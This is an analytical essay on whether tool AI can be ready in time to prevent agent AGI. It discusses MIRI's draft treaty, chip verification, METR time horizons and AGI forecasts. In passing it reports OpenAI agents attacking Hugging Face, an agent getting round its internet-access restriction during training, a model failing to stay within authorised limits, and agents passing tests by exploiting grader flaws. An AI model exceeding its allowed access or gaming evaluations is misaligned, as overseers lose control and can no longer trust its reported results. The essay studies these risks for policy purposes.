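Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about this in 2021, in online conversations that MIRI later published. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years after it became possible. In that time, one of them would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a version that would destroy the world. To illustrate how drastic the step would have to be, he imagined an AI that designs self-replicating nanomachines to melt all the world's graphics processors. He didn't think this was the safest choice, but he thought anything effective would be similarly extreme.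 He reasoned that if people could do such a thing without a very powerful AI, they could do it already.

He thought *P* was far above *S*. A machine able to solve such a problem would have to be extremely good at finding ways around obstacles, which could include people. Asking it only for a plan would not help much, because the dangerous part was the search that produced the plan.

Ngo doubted that scientific ability and dangerous goals had to develop together. People make discoveries without relentlessly pursuing a single aim, so an AI might become much better than people at science while still fairly harmless. It could then help with safety research, or with something else that made the situation less desperate.

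Language models now contribute to research, and they don't seem to need a fixed lifelong goal to do so, which gives Ngo's view some support. But none of them could do anything on the scale Yudkowsky had in mind, so they can't show that *P* is below *S*. OpenAI had already lost control of what its agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and those agents were also well short of that scale.

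However, *P* depends on who cooperates. Yudkowsky was asking what one group could do while everyone else kept working toward AGI. If the governments that control the chips want to stop, nobody has to melt the chips. MIRI, which he co-founded, now campaigns for an agreement between governments, and that plan doesn't need a superhuman machine.

### What inspectors could check

Each country in such an agreement would want to know that the others weren't cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for MIRI, reviews the available ways to check, with a deal between the United States and China in mind. It recommends tracking chips from the few factories that make them, and relying less on searches for secret data centres. A country could spread one large training run over many small sites, each of which might be hard to find.

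Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, and could leave cameras behind to check that the chips weren't moved. In future, chips might also report their own location. A chip would use a secret key to sign its replies to servers around the world, and the delay before each reply arrived would limit how far the chip could be from that server. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from a different place.

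The inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing. One method is to account for the hours they spend working. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The owner declares how it used them, and inspectors confirm 7.1 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the unconfirmed 100,000 chip-hours are enough for about 1.4 × 10^23 operations. That is well short of 10^24, the limit on training that MIRI later proposed, but the same gap every month would reach the limit in seven months.

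Inspectors could confirm the declared work by repeating a sample of it on computers that both countries trust. Scher and Thiergart admit that such computers would be very hard to provide, because each side would suspect the other of tampering with them.

Limits on communication between chips look more practical. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, whereas a chatbot mostly sends and receives text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. These limits would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see the owner's code.

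Engineers could also attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could record samples of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, and its casing could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. They thought most of the other mechanisms would also take years to develop, except for simple inspections, interviews and whistleblower protection.

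*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), a later review, described six largely independent layers of checks, using features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. Several layers help because a cheat has to get past all of them. But the review similarly concluded that many of the technologies did not exist yet, or that nobody had tested them against a determined opponent.

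Greater access can often make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart emphasise. An inspector who can walk around a data centre doesn't need its chips to report their location. Governments can therefore either wait for better devices or accept more intrusive inspections.

Tool AI could make that choice less painful. If two governments trusted the same model, it could check a laboratory's secret code and report to inspectors only whether the laboratory had broken the rules. The model would have to read code reliably and, more problematically, both governments would need proof that neither had tampered with it. Developers could also train their models to refuse to help anyone violate an agreement. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of work would probably achieve this for the models of their time, but that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

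### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's researchers published a complete draft agreement that such inspectors might enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) aims to prevent AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. It also aims to halt AI development before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research, since such an AGI might quickly produce superintelligence. The motive, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

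A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and would not restrict smaller ones. People could keep using existing models, even though many exceeded the limit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, they would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster could therefore run some experiments, but a large training run would take too long.

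Better algorithms make a small cluster more useful. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch would shrink just as fast. If 16 chips is the right limit today, the limit would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, or in one year at the sixteenfold annual rate that MIRI's other study found for followers. Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is practical and consider morally undesirable.

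They therefore propose to ban large training runs and research that leads to more capable general AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would check that the permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods. The draft makes exceptions for narrow applications such as driverless cars.

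The transformer shows how hard it would be to enforce this exception. It began as a translation system, and its largest version took about 2 × 10^19 operations to train, less than 1/400 of the monitoring threshold. Inspectors would never have seen the run, and an exemption for translation research might well have covered the project. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for language models by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry that sudden gains like this could come with little warning. A ban would have to cover some research that looks narrow and harmless, or it could miss the next such advance.

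They also argue against delaying the ban. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a country can't easily stop others from running it, and controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training them. Chips also spread over time, which makes them harder to find.

Verification can reveal secret violations, but it can't stop a country that openly ignores the rules. The draft relies on export controls and sanctions to stop such a country and, if these fail, on action to disrupt its project. A country that left the agreement could resume development quickly because it would still have its monitored chips. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose the milder version so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI.

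The draft estimates that if the United States paused without China, it would lose its lead in about six months. A pause by the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Almost everyone would eventually have to join or face pressure from those who had. The draft said in 2025 that the political will for such a pause did not exist, and it suggested starting with milder steps to build confidence.

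They acknowledge that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse because one to ten people might control a superintelligence with little public oversight. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is many decades away would be accepting surveillance now to avoid a danger that might not arrive in their lifetime.

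### Catching every attempt

A preventer has to catch every serious attempt, so even a very good detection system may not be good enough. If the preventer catches each attempt independently with probability *d*, the chance of catching all *N* attempts is *d*^*N*. Long jobs are difficult for an agent that can't correct its mistakes for the same reason, since it has to get every step right.

| Attempts | 95% detection | 99% detection | 99.9% detection |
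|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | 0.7% | 61% |

With 50 attempts to build agent AGI, a system that misses one in twenty will very likely let at least one through. To have a 95% chance of catching them all, it can miss only about one in a thousand. With 500 attempts, it can miss only about one in ten thousand.

As the cost of building an agent AGI falls, the number of attempts rises. Suppose the cost halves every year, as in the earlier invented example, and the number of secret attempts doubles every year as more organisations can afford one. If there are two attempts in the first year, there will be 510 in total after eight years. With a 99% chance of detecting each attempt, the chance of catching them all is about 0.6%. If the cost stayed the same and there were two attempts every year, there would be only 16 in total, and the chance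 of catching them all would be 85%. The cost model suggests that the cost could fall considerably faster than by half each year.

This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Many secret projects would fail even if inspectors never found them. If only one in ten undetected projects can build an agent AGI, then with 50 attempts and 95% detection, the chance that nobody succeeds is about 78% rather than 8%. A good chance of being caught would also deter people from trying.

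Attempts are unlikely to be independent either. At one extreme, they might all exploit the same blind spot. Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of catching every attempt, however many there were, and a 5% chance of missing them all. This is a reason to use several detection methods that fail in different ways.

On the other hand, inspectors have to find a project early enough to stop it, and a government has to be willing to act on what they report. Both become harder as agent AGI gets easier to build, because projects can be finished sooner and restarted elsewhere more easily. A larger share of undetected projects would probably also succeed.

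### Defences and rival products

If prevention is likely to fail eventually, it also matters whether society could withstand a hostile agent. Defensive tools would have to find software flaws before attackers do, detect new diseases early, and recognise fraud and manipulation. The strongest current example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which searches for software flaws.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought make a broader case for such tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They include tools that help people forecast and reason, help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, or address particular dangers such as pandemics. They argue that people can influence which AI abilities arrive first. For example, a team could collect the right data and build the surrounding software in advance, so that a defensive tool is ready as soon as the underlying model is good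 enough. When AI is improving quickly, having a tool even a few months earlier could matter a great deal.

Defence needs less political power than prevention, because a hospital or software company can adopt a defence without anyone else's agreement. But governments may still have to act where an attack on a vulnerable system would also harm people other than its owner. They could require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their orders, or require power companies to install security updates.

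Scher and colleagues think defences are worthwhile but insufficient. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to use and very hard to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage at first. For example, attackers can use an AI that finds software flaws as soon as it appears, while defenders may need months to repair every affected machine. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapons that nobody has prepared for. Defensive tools therefore look much more useful against weak or moderately capable agents than against the kind MIRI fears.

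Good tool AI products might also reduce demand for agent AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He proposes developing powerful AI that lacks at least one of these, such as a very intelligent general adviser with little autonomy. He argues that such tools could provide most of what people want from AGI, including medical advances and higher productivity.

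Present tools already do much of what Aguirre describes, and companies have rushed to build agents anyway. He would change their incentives by making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, and by reducing the burden on safer designs. This could change a company's decision about human review. In the earlier example, reviewing a task cost $396. Suppose the review prevents a $1 million accident in 0.2% of cases, but the company would pay only a tenth of the damage. The review then saves the company an average of $200, which is less than it costs, so the company prefers an unsupervised agent. If the company had to pay for all of the damage, the review would save it an average of $2,000, and it would keep the review.

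Liability won't deter a state, a criminal group or a researcher who cares more about being first than about money. Aguirre therefore also wants a legal cap on computing, at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running it. The cap does prevent others from building agent AGI, and it needs the same kind of verification as the MIRI draft.

His training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's limit. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. If they become ten times more efficient each year, the same drop would take three years. So the two proposals differ mainly in how much time they would leave to revise the rules, and less in which machines they would eventually allow.

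### If tools solve the safety problem

Karnofsky also thought that prevention might be unnecessary. If people using tools answered the Singularity Institute's questions first, and the answers showed how to build a safe agent AGI, the world wouldn't have to stop anyone from building one. In his last email to Tallinn, he said the most likely outcome was that narrow AI would overtake the institute's work, possibly by contributing to research on friendliness.

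His email of 21 June gave two examples. A specialised "philosopher AI" might be superhuman only at philosophy. Another tool, expert in psychology and social science, might show that a theory of friendliness would have almost no effect on the people who eventually built AGI. Either would make the institute's work irrelevant, but the philosopher AI might make AGI safer, while the social science tool would only show that the institute had been wasting its time. This difference didn't matter for much of Karnofsky's argument, which was about whether the charity deserved donations, but it matters a lot for whether prevention is still needed.

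Tallinn accepted that a team with narrow AI might understand AGI better than the institute did, but he wanted a plausible story of how such a team would form. In his experience, people who developed narrow AI usually hadn't thought about AGI safety at all. That has changed. Anthropic and other leading developers now employ safety researchers and use AI to help them.

The closest thing to a test so far is the Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on a problem about supervising stronger models. It suggests that AI can already speed up at least small-scale safety research when people choose the problem and can score the answers, but it used agents rather than tool AI. A superhuman philosopher would also face a harder problem, because people have no way to score a theory of what an AGI should want.

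Scher and colleagues doubt that automated safety research can replace a long pause. Early AGIs might be too weak to solve the safety problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use before it was solved. The research would also require either a trustworthy AI or a way to get useful work from an untrusted one. They accept that the plan could work but think nobody should risk the world on it.

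Tools have an advantage over agents here, because a tool that proposes a safety method leaves the testing to people, but they still have to judge whether the method would work on machines more capable than any they can test. Karnofsky himself wrote on 26 May that even if useful research on friendliness were available, he wouldn't trust it enough to release an AGI that had modified itself beyond recognition.

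Even a correct solution would protect people only if the builders of agent AGI used it. If it made an AGI slower or more expensive, a careless or hurried developer might leave it out. And an AGI that reliably did what its owner wanted would still be dangerous if its owner wanted to take over the world. Most developers don't want a disaster, so a cheap and convincing solution would leave far fewer projects to stop. Governments would still have to require the remaining developers to use it, and would need a way to check that they did.

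## Is tool AI likely to be ready before agent AGI?

Karnofsky's hope that tools would solve the safety problem depends on the tools arriving while there is still time to use them. He and Yudkowsky argued about this when they met in 2013. Yudkowsky wanted to work out in advance what goals a safe AGI should have. Karnofsky agreed that someone would have to solve the philosophical problems this raises, but he thought later AI would provide "a much better tool" for solving them. In MIRI's transcript, he says the right laboratory is one where researchers can poke at a working AI, not one where they have only theory.

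Yudkowsky answered, according to MIRI's summary, that AI might develop faster than anyone would like and be harder to control. By the time the tools were much better, people might lack the time or ability to make progress before somebody built an unfriendly AI. He also doubted that anyone could build AIs that were both safe and extremely helpful with these problems.

Yudkowsky had another reason to expect agents first. He said an oracle with no goals might be possible but would take about 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. He expected advanced AI to help design itself, and he couldn't see how a system without goals would have design goals. Amodei suggested a system that searches internally for good answers, much as an agent does, but only prints them. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to build that. Amodei also said that ordinary automated tools might help programmers nearly as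 much as an agent would, and that developers might get these tools earlier and be able to test them as much as they wanted.

Language models seem closer to what Amodei suggested. ChatGPT appeared nine years later, although nobody had built a Friendly AI first, and people now use AI assistants to help build the next ones. But Yudkowsky was talking about a complete and very powerful mind, and his warning about time doesn't depend on the 50 years.

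General tools did come before general agents, by about two years in the case of chatbots. Whether tools good enough for *prevention* will come before agent AGI is a harder question. Suppose such tools exist from date *t*₁, people need *w* years to put them to use, and somebody would otherwise build agent AGI at date *t*₂. The tools are in time only if

*t*₁ + *w* < *t*₂

If agent AGI would arrive at the end of 2028 and governments need three years to agree on limits and set up inspections, the tools had to be ready by the end of 2025.

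### How far agents have come

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast agents are improving. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then has an AI agent try each task and fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In simplified form the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the agent succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The agent itself may need only a few minutes.

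A 50% success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. Those two numbers imply a *β* of about 0.53, and the same curve would put the horizon for 99% success at about nine seconds. That last estimate is unreliable because METR's tasks can't measure such high success rates well. But an agent that can sometimes do two days' work may still fail at short tasks too often for people to leave it unsupervised.

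The 50% horizon METR measures has grown greatly since 2019. The first three figures below come from an older version of its tests. The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's account of METR's newest results.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
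| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours, after a correction |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

METR used to estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which means it slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending. There was no sign of a slowdown by November. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

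In May 2026, METR called any figure above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer tasks. Timing long tasks is expensive because it means paying experts to spend days on each one. For some tasks, METR estimates how long a person would take because nobody has finished them.

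*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 40 hours, or one work week, could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis, and at 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of any milestone by only about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, which could distort the trend.

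Equal multiples on the chart may not be equally hard to achieve either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but not the progress since 2025, which is in the range where difficulty rises steadily with task length.

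Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose an agent honestly completes 45% of the 40-hour tasks and passes another 10% by exploiting a flaw in the automatic test. Its horizon is longer than 40 hours if the evaluators count those passes and shorter if they don't. Counting them credits the agent with work it never did, but rejecting them may hide an ability to do the work properly. This choice matters more as models get better at finding such flaws.

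### A work week in a test, three hours at the office

OpenAI's own records show much shorter horizons in real work than METR's tests do. In a November update to its research on AI agents, OpenAI estimated how often they completed its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, was therefore about three hours at most, when the best models were reaching a work week on METR's tests.

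Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks have misled forecasters because tests that a computer can mark automatically favour tidy tasks, while real work is untidy, even in programming. He adds that the length of tasks OpenAI's models can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the best-known forecasts would predict.

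Naam is right that a work week of benchmark tasks differs from a work week in an office. His point about growth is weaker, because people change what they ask agents to do. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. If staff gave agents harder tasks, their success rate would rise more slowly than their ability.

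The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but on only 29% of attempts to build training environments and 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's specialists said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. One thought he was still better than the AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure that this would last.

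METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for Karnofsky's hope for better tools, because the problems he wanted to leave to them were philosophical. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so developers are improving the skills needed to build the next AI faster than those needed to decide what goals it should have. If this continues, agents able to build their successors will arrive before tools that can help with philosophy.

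### What the forecasts measure

A report on Anthropic has recently moved several forecasts forward. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's research, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) summarises the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still ran the research, mainly using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

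The public can't check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted within days. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had put member Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" at mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress much. A company with one would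 rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

The group used several methods to estimate these dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about research gives July or September 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. A model that gave one observation such a low probability may be wrong in other ways, and Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors.

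Measured time horizons are hard to convert into a date for an automated coder. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo had earlier lowered the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% success, from three years to one. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a fourteenth of its 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, it is about three hours. Reaching a work year of 2,000 hours would then take about nine and a half more doublings, or 34 months at the current rate, which gives a date of mid-2029. A date of 2027 or 2028 therefore requires further acceleration of the trend, a lower required horizon or a different method.

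In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people have overreacted. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

Larger panels expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, and their median date was 2050. Experienced forecasters with good records said 2047. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the July 2026 median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it comes from differences between the questions.

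| Milestone | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Automated researchers are worth more than the best people without AI | Probably 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Weakly general AI | One system passes a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 (Metaculus) |
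| First general AI system | One system passes harder tests and can also assemble a model car | October 2032 (Metaculus) |
| AGI | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (forecasters) |

An automated coder could be hopeless at law or medicine, so its arrival date is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. The video game requirement could delay the weaker Metaculus milestone even if a system were excellent at everything else, and the stronger milestone requires a robot. An agent AGI that worked only through a computer might exist for years before it met Metaculus's criteria.

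The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The experts' answers together therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050, and their median without that condition would be later. The AI Futures forecast of 2027 assumes no deliberate slowdown, although the group is calling for one. It also includes systems that a company keeps to itself, while the Metaculus question covers publicly known ones.

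None of these milestones distinguishes tools from agents, and nobody seems to have published a forecast of when tools will be good enough to prevent agent AGI. Such a forecast would be hard to make because the capability needed depends on how many governments cooperate. The same general models also serve as both tools and agents, so a breakthrough that makes tools ready a year sooner will probably bring agents forward by about as much. Better models are therefore unlikely to give tools a longer lead unless something else holds agents back.

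### Scenarios in which tools come first

The fullest description of a future built on tools is Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In its scenario for 2035, people use powerful, controllable systems, often narrow in scope, to speed up progress without replacing human judgement. Foresight Institute says that this scenario and its companion, about decentralised and defensive technology, are neither predictions nor endorsements.

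Petrini and Erkers call the scenario plausible under two conditions. Developers, or the governments that regulate them, must choose tools over agents and stick to that choice for about ten years. Tools must also provide most of the benefits that people hope to get from AGI, or the temptation to build agents will keep growing. The second condition looks easier to meet, given what specialised systems have already done in biology and weather forecasting, while companies have been choosing to build agents since 2023.

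Nearly all the experts interviewed for the project preferred a future with tool AI, at least for the near term. A reader found that hard to reconcile with an informal survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents. In the same discussion, a reply on behalf of Foresight Institute suggested that the experts saw tools mainly as an interim stage, and that people could build AGI later, once they had learned to live with tools and were better prepared. Under that plan, someone would still have to decide when to end the delay.

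In other scenarios, tools come first because agents fail to improve. In *AI in 2035*, stdm assumes that nobody makes a fundamental leap towards AGI and that generally useful agents are still ten years away. stdm calls these assumptions mild, but they were easier to defend in 2025 than they are now that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the company's shorter research tasks alone. The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios in July 2025, which AI World explains differ in how fast AI advances and how many actors control it. In some of them, capabilities plateau. If they plateaued at narrower applications, tools would stay ahead without anyone enforcing a ban, but METR's trend showed no plateau by November 2026.

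### What could change the order

Developers held back their own agents several times in 2026. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack was one case, and in August Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then promised to pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" (letting a model operate other software) for its most capable models. Read literally, the promise allowed staff to keep asking the models questions, so it would have limited OpenAI's best agents to working as tools for a while.

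Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The delay was brief, and by late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated it as the first of its released models to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Holding back a release also doesn't stop the developer from using the model. Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released, and it finished training three of them between July and October.

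In September, Amodei argued for a more general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted laboratories to admit outside evaluators, then companies to coordinate on the speed of progress, then countries to cooperate. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Lifland and colleagues want to go further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

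Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure for companies that want to limit their pace. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so companies could agree on how fast it may fall. Because better prediction improves both tools and agents, such a limit would give people more time to use the tools they have but wouldn't change whether tool AI or agent AGI comes first. To change the order, companies would have to limit what makes a model an agent, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks or permission to act without approval.

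No government had imposed that kind of limit by the end of September. Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks about AI. Although an agreement to talk falls far short of an agreement on inspections, the talks could eventually lead to limits on agents.

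Companies have a financial incentive to build agents. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that is about $600,000, more than most companies pay a researcher. When OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Spending on agents can't be neatly separated from spending on tools, because one trained model serves as both. But a company that gave up agents while its rivals kept them would lose something its researchers value highly.

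### If agents come soon

If a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2027 and agent AGI followed soon afterwards, people using tool AI would keep their advantage in work like designing bridges only until customers and regulators trusted the agents. Tools for preventing agent AGI from being built would have to be ready within about a year. New devices for monitoring chips would probably not be ready by then, so governments would have to rely on methods that already work, such as counting chips and interviewing staff.

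Defensive tools could still reduce the harm, such as by helping laboratories guard their models against theft, and other tools could help with safety research where people can check the answers. Karnofsky's philosophical tool would come too late, if it came at all, and Yudkowsky's 2013 warning would have been correct. Tools would even have made agent AGI arrive sooner, because much of Anthropic's acceleration so far comes from people using AI as a research assistant.

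### If agents stay unreliable

Agents might also get better at long tasks while remaining too unreliable to work alone. OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how long this could last. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. Success rates can't pass 100%, so it makes sense to extrapolate the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which grew about 3.6-fold over that time. At the same rate, agents would reach 95% in about mid-2028 and 99% in early 2029. This assumes that researchers keep setting similar tasks and that the last few per cent are no harder to gain than the rest, though they usually are, as makers of driverless cars found.

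Even 99% reliability would apply only to tasks of about a day, and agent AGI would need to run projects that last for months. Unreliability could therefore keep people in charge of important work into the 2030s, although an unexpected advance could end the delay much sooner. In the meantime, people with good tools would match agents in most fields because they could catch the errors. Engineers would have time to build and test monitoring devices, and safety researchers would have a working AI to study in the laboratory.

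But a lack of judgement limits tools as well. A model that is too bad at choosing research directions to run a laboratory will also give poor advice on how to restrain other countries' laboratories. Agents would also keep getting cheaper to build during the delay, so once somebody solved the reliability problem, many groups could soon afford to copy the solution.

### If governments hold agents back

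In the remaining case, governments agree to limit agents before anyone builds an agent AGI. The agreement itself prevents agent AGI. Tool AI makes the agreement easier to enforce, and easier to live with because the public would still get new medicines and better software. The Foresight Institute's scenario is an example of this case.

How good the tools could become would depend on the terms. MIRI's draft would stop large training runs for all general models, so general tools would improve mainly through better software around existing models. Aguirre's much higher cap would allow stronger advisers, but these would also be easier to turn into agents and so would need closer guarding.

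The main benefit of a worldwide halt to building AI would be time. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser said that several approaches would open up if somebody convinced the whole world to stop, so that people could then build AI in "the safest, slowest way possible". Even Yudkowsky's goal-free oracle, with its extra 50 years of work, would be worth considering then. An agreement between the United States and China alone would probably provide much less time, since MIRI's researchers expect others to catch up within a couple of years. That might be long enough to build monitoring devices and bring more countries in, but it would be very little time to settle what goals an AGI should have, with or without better tools.
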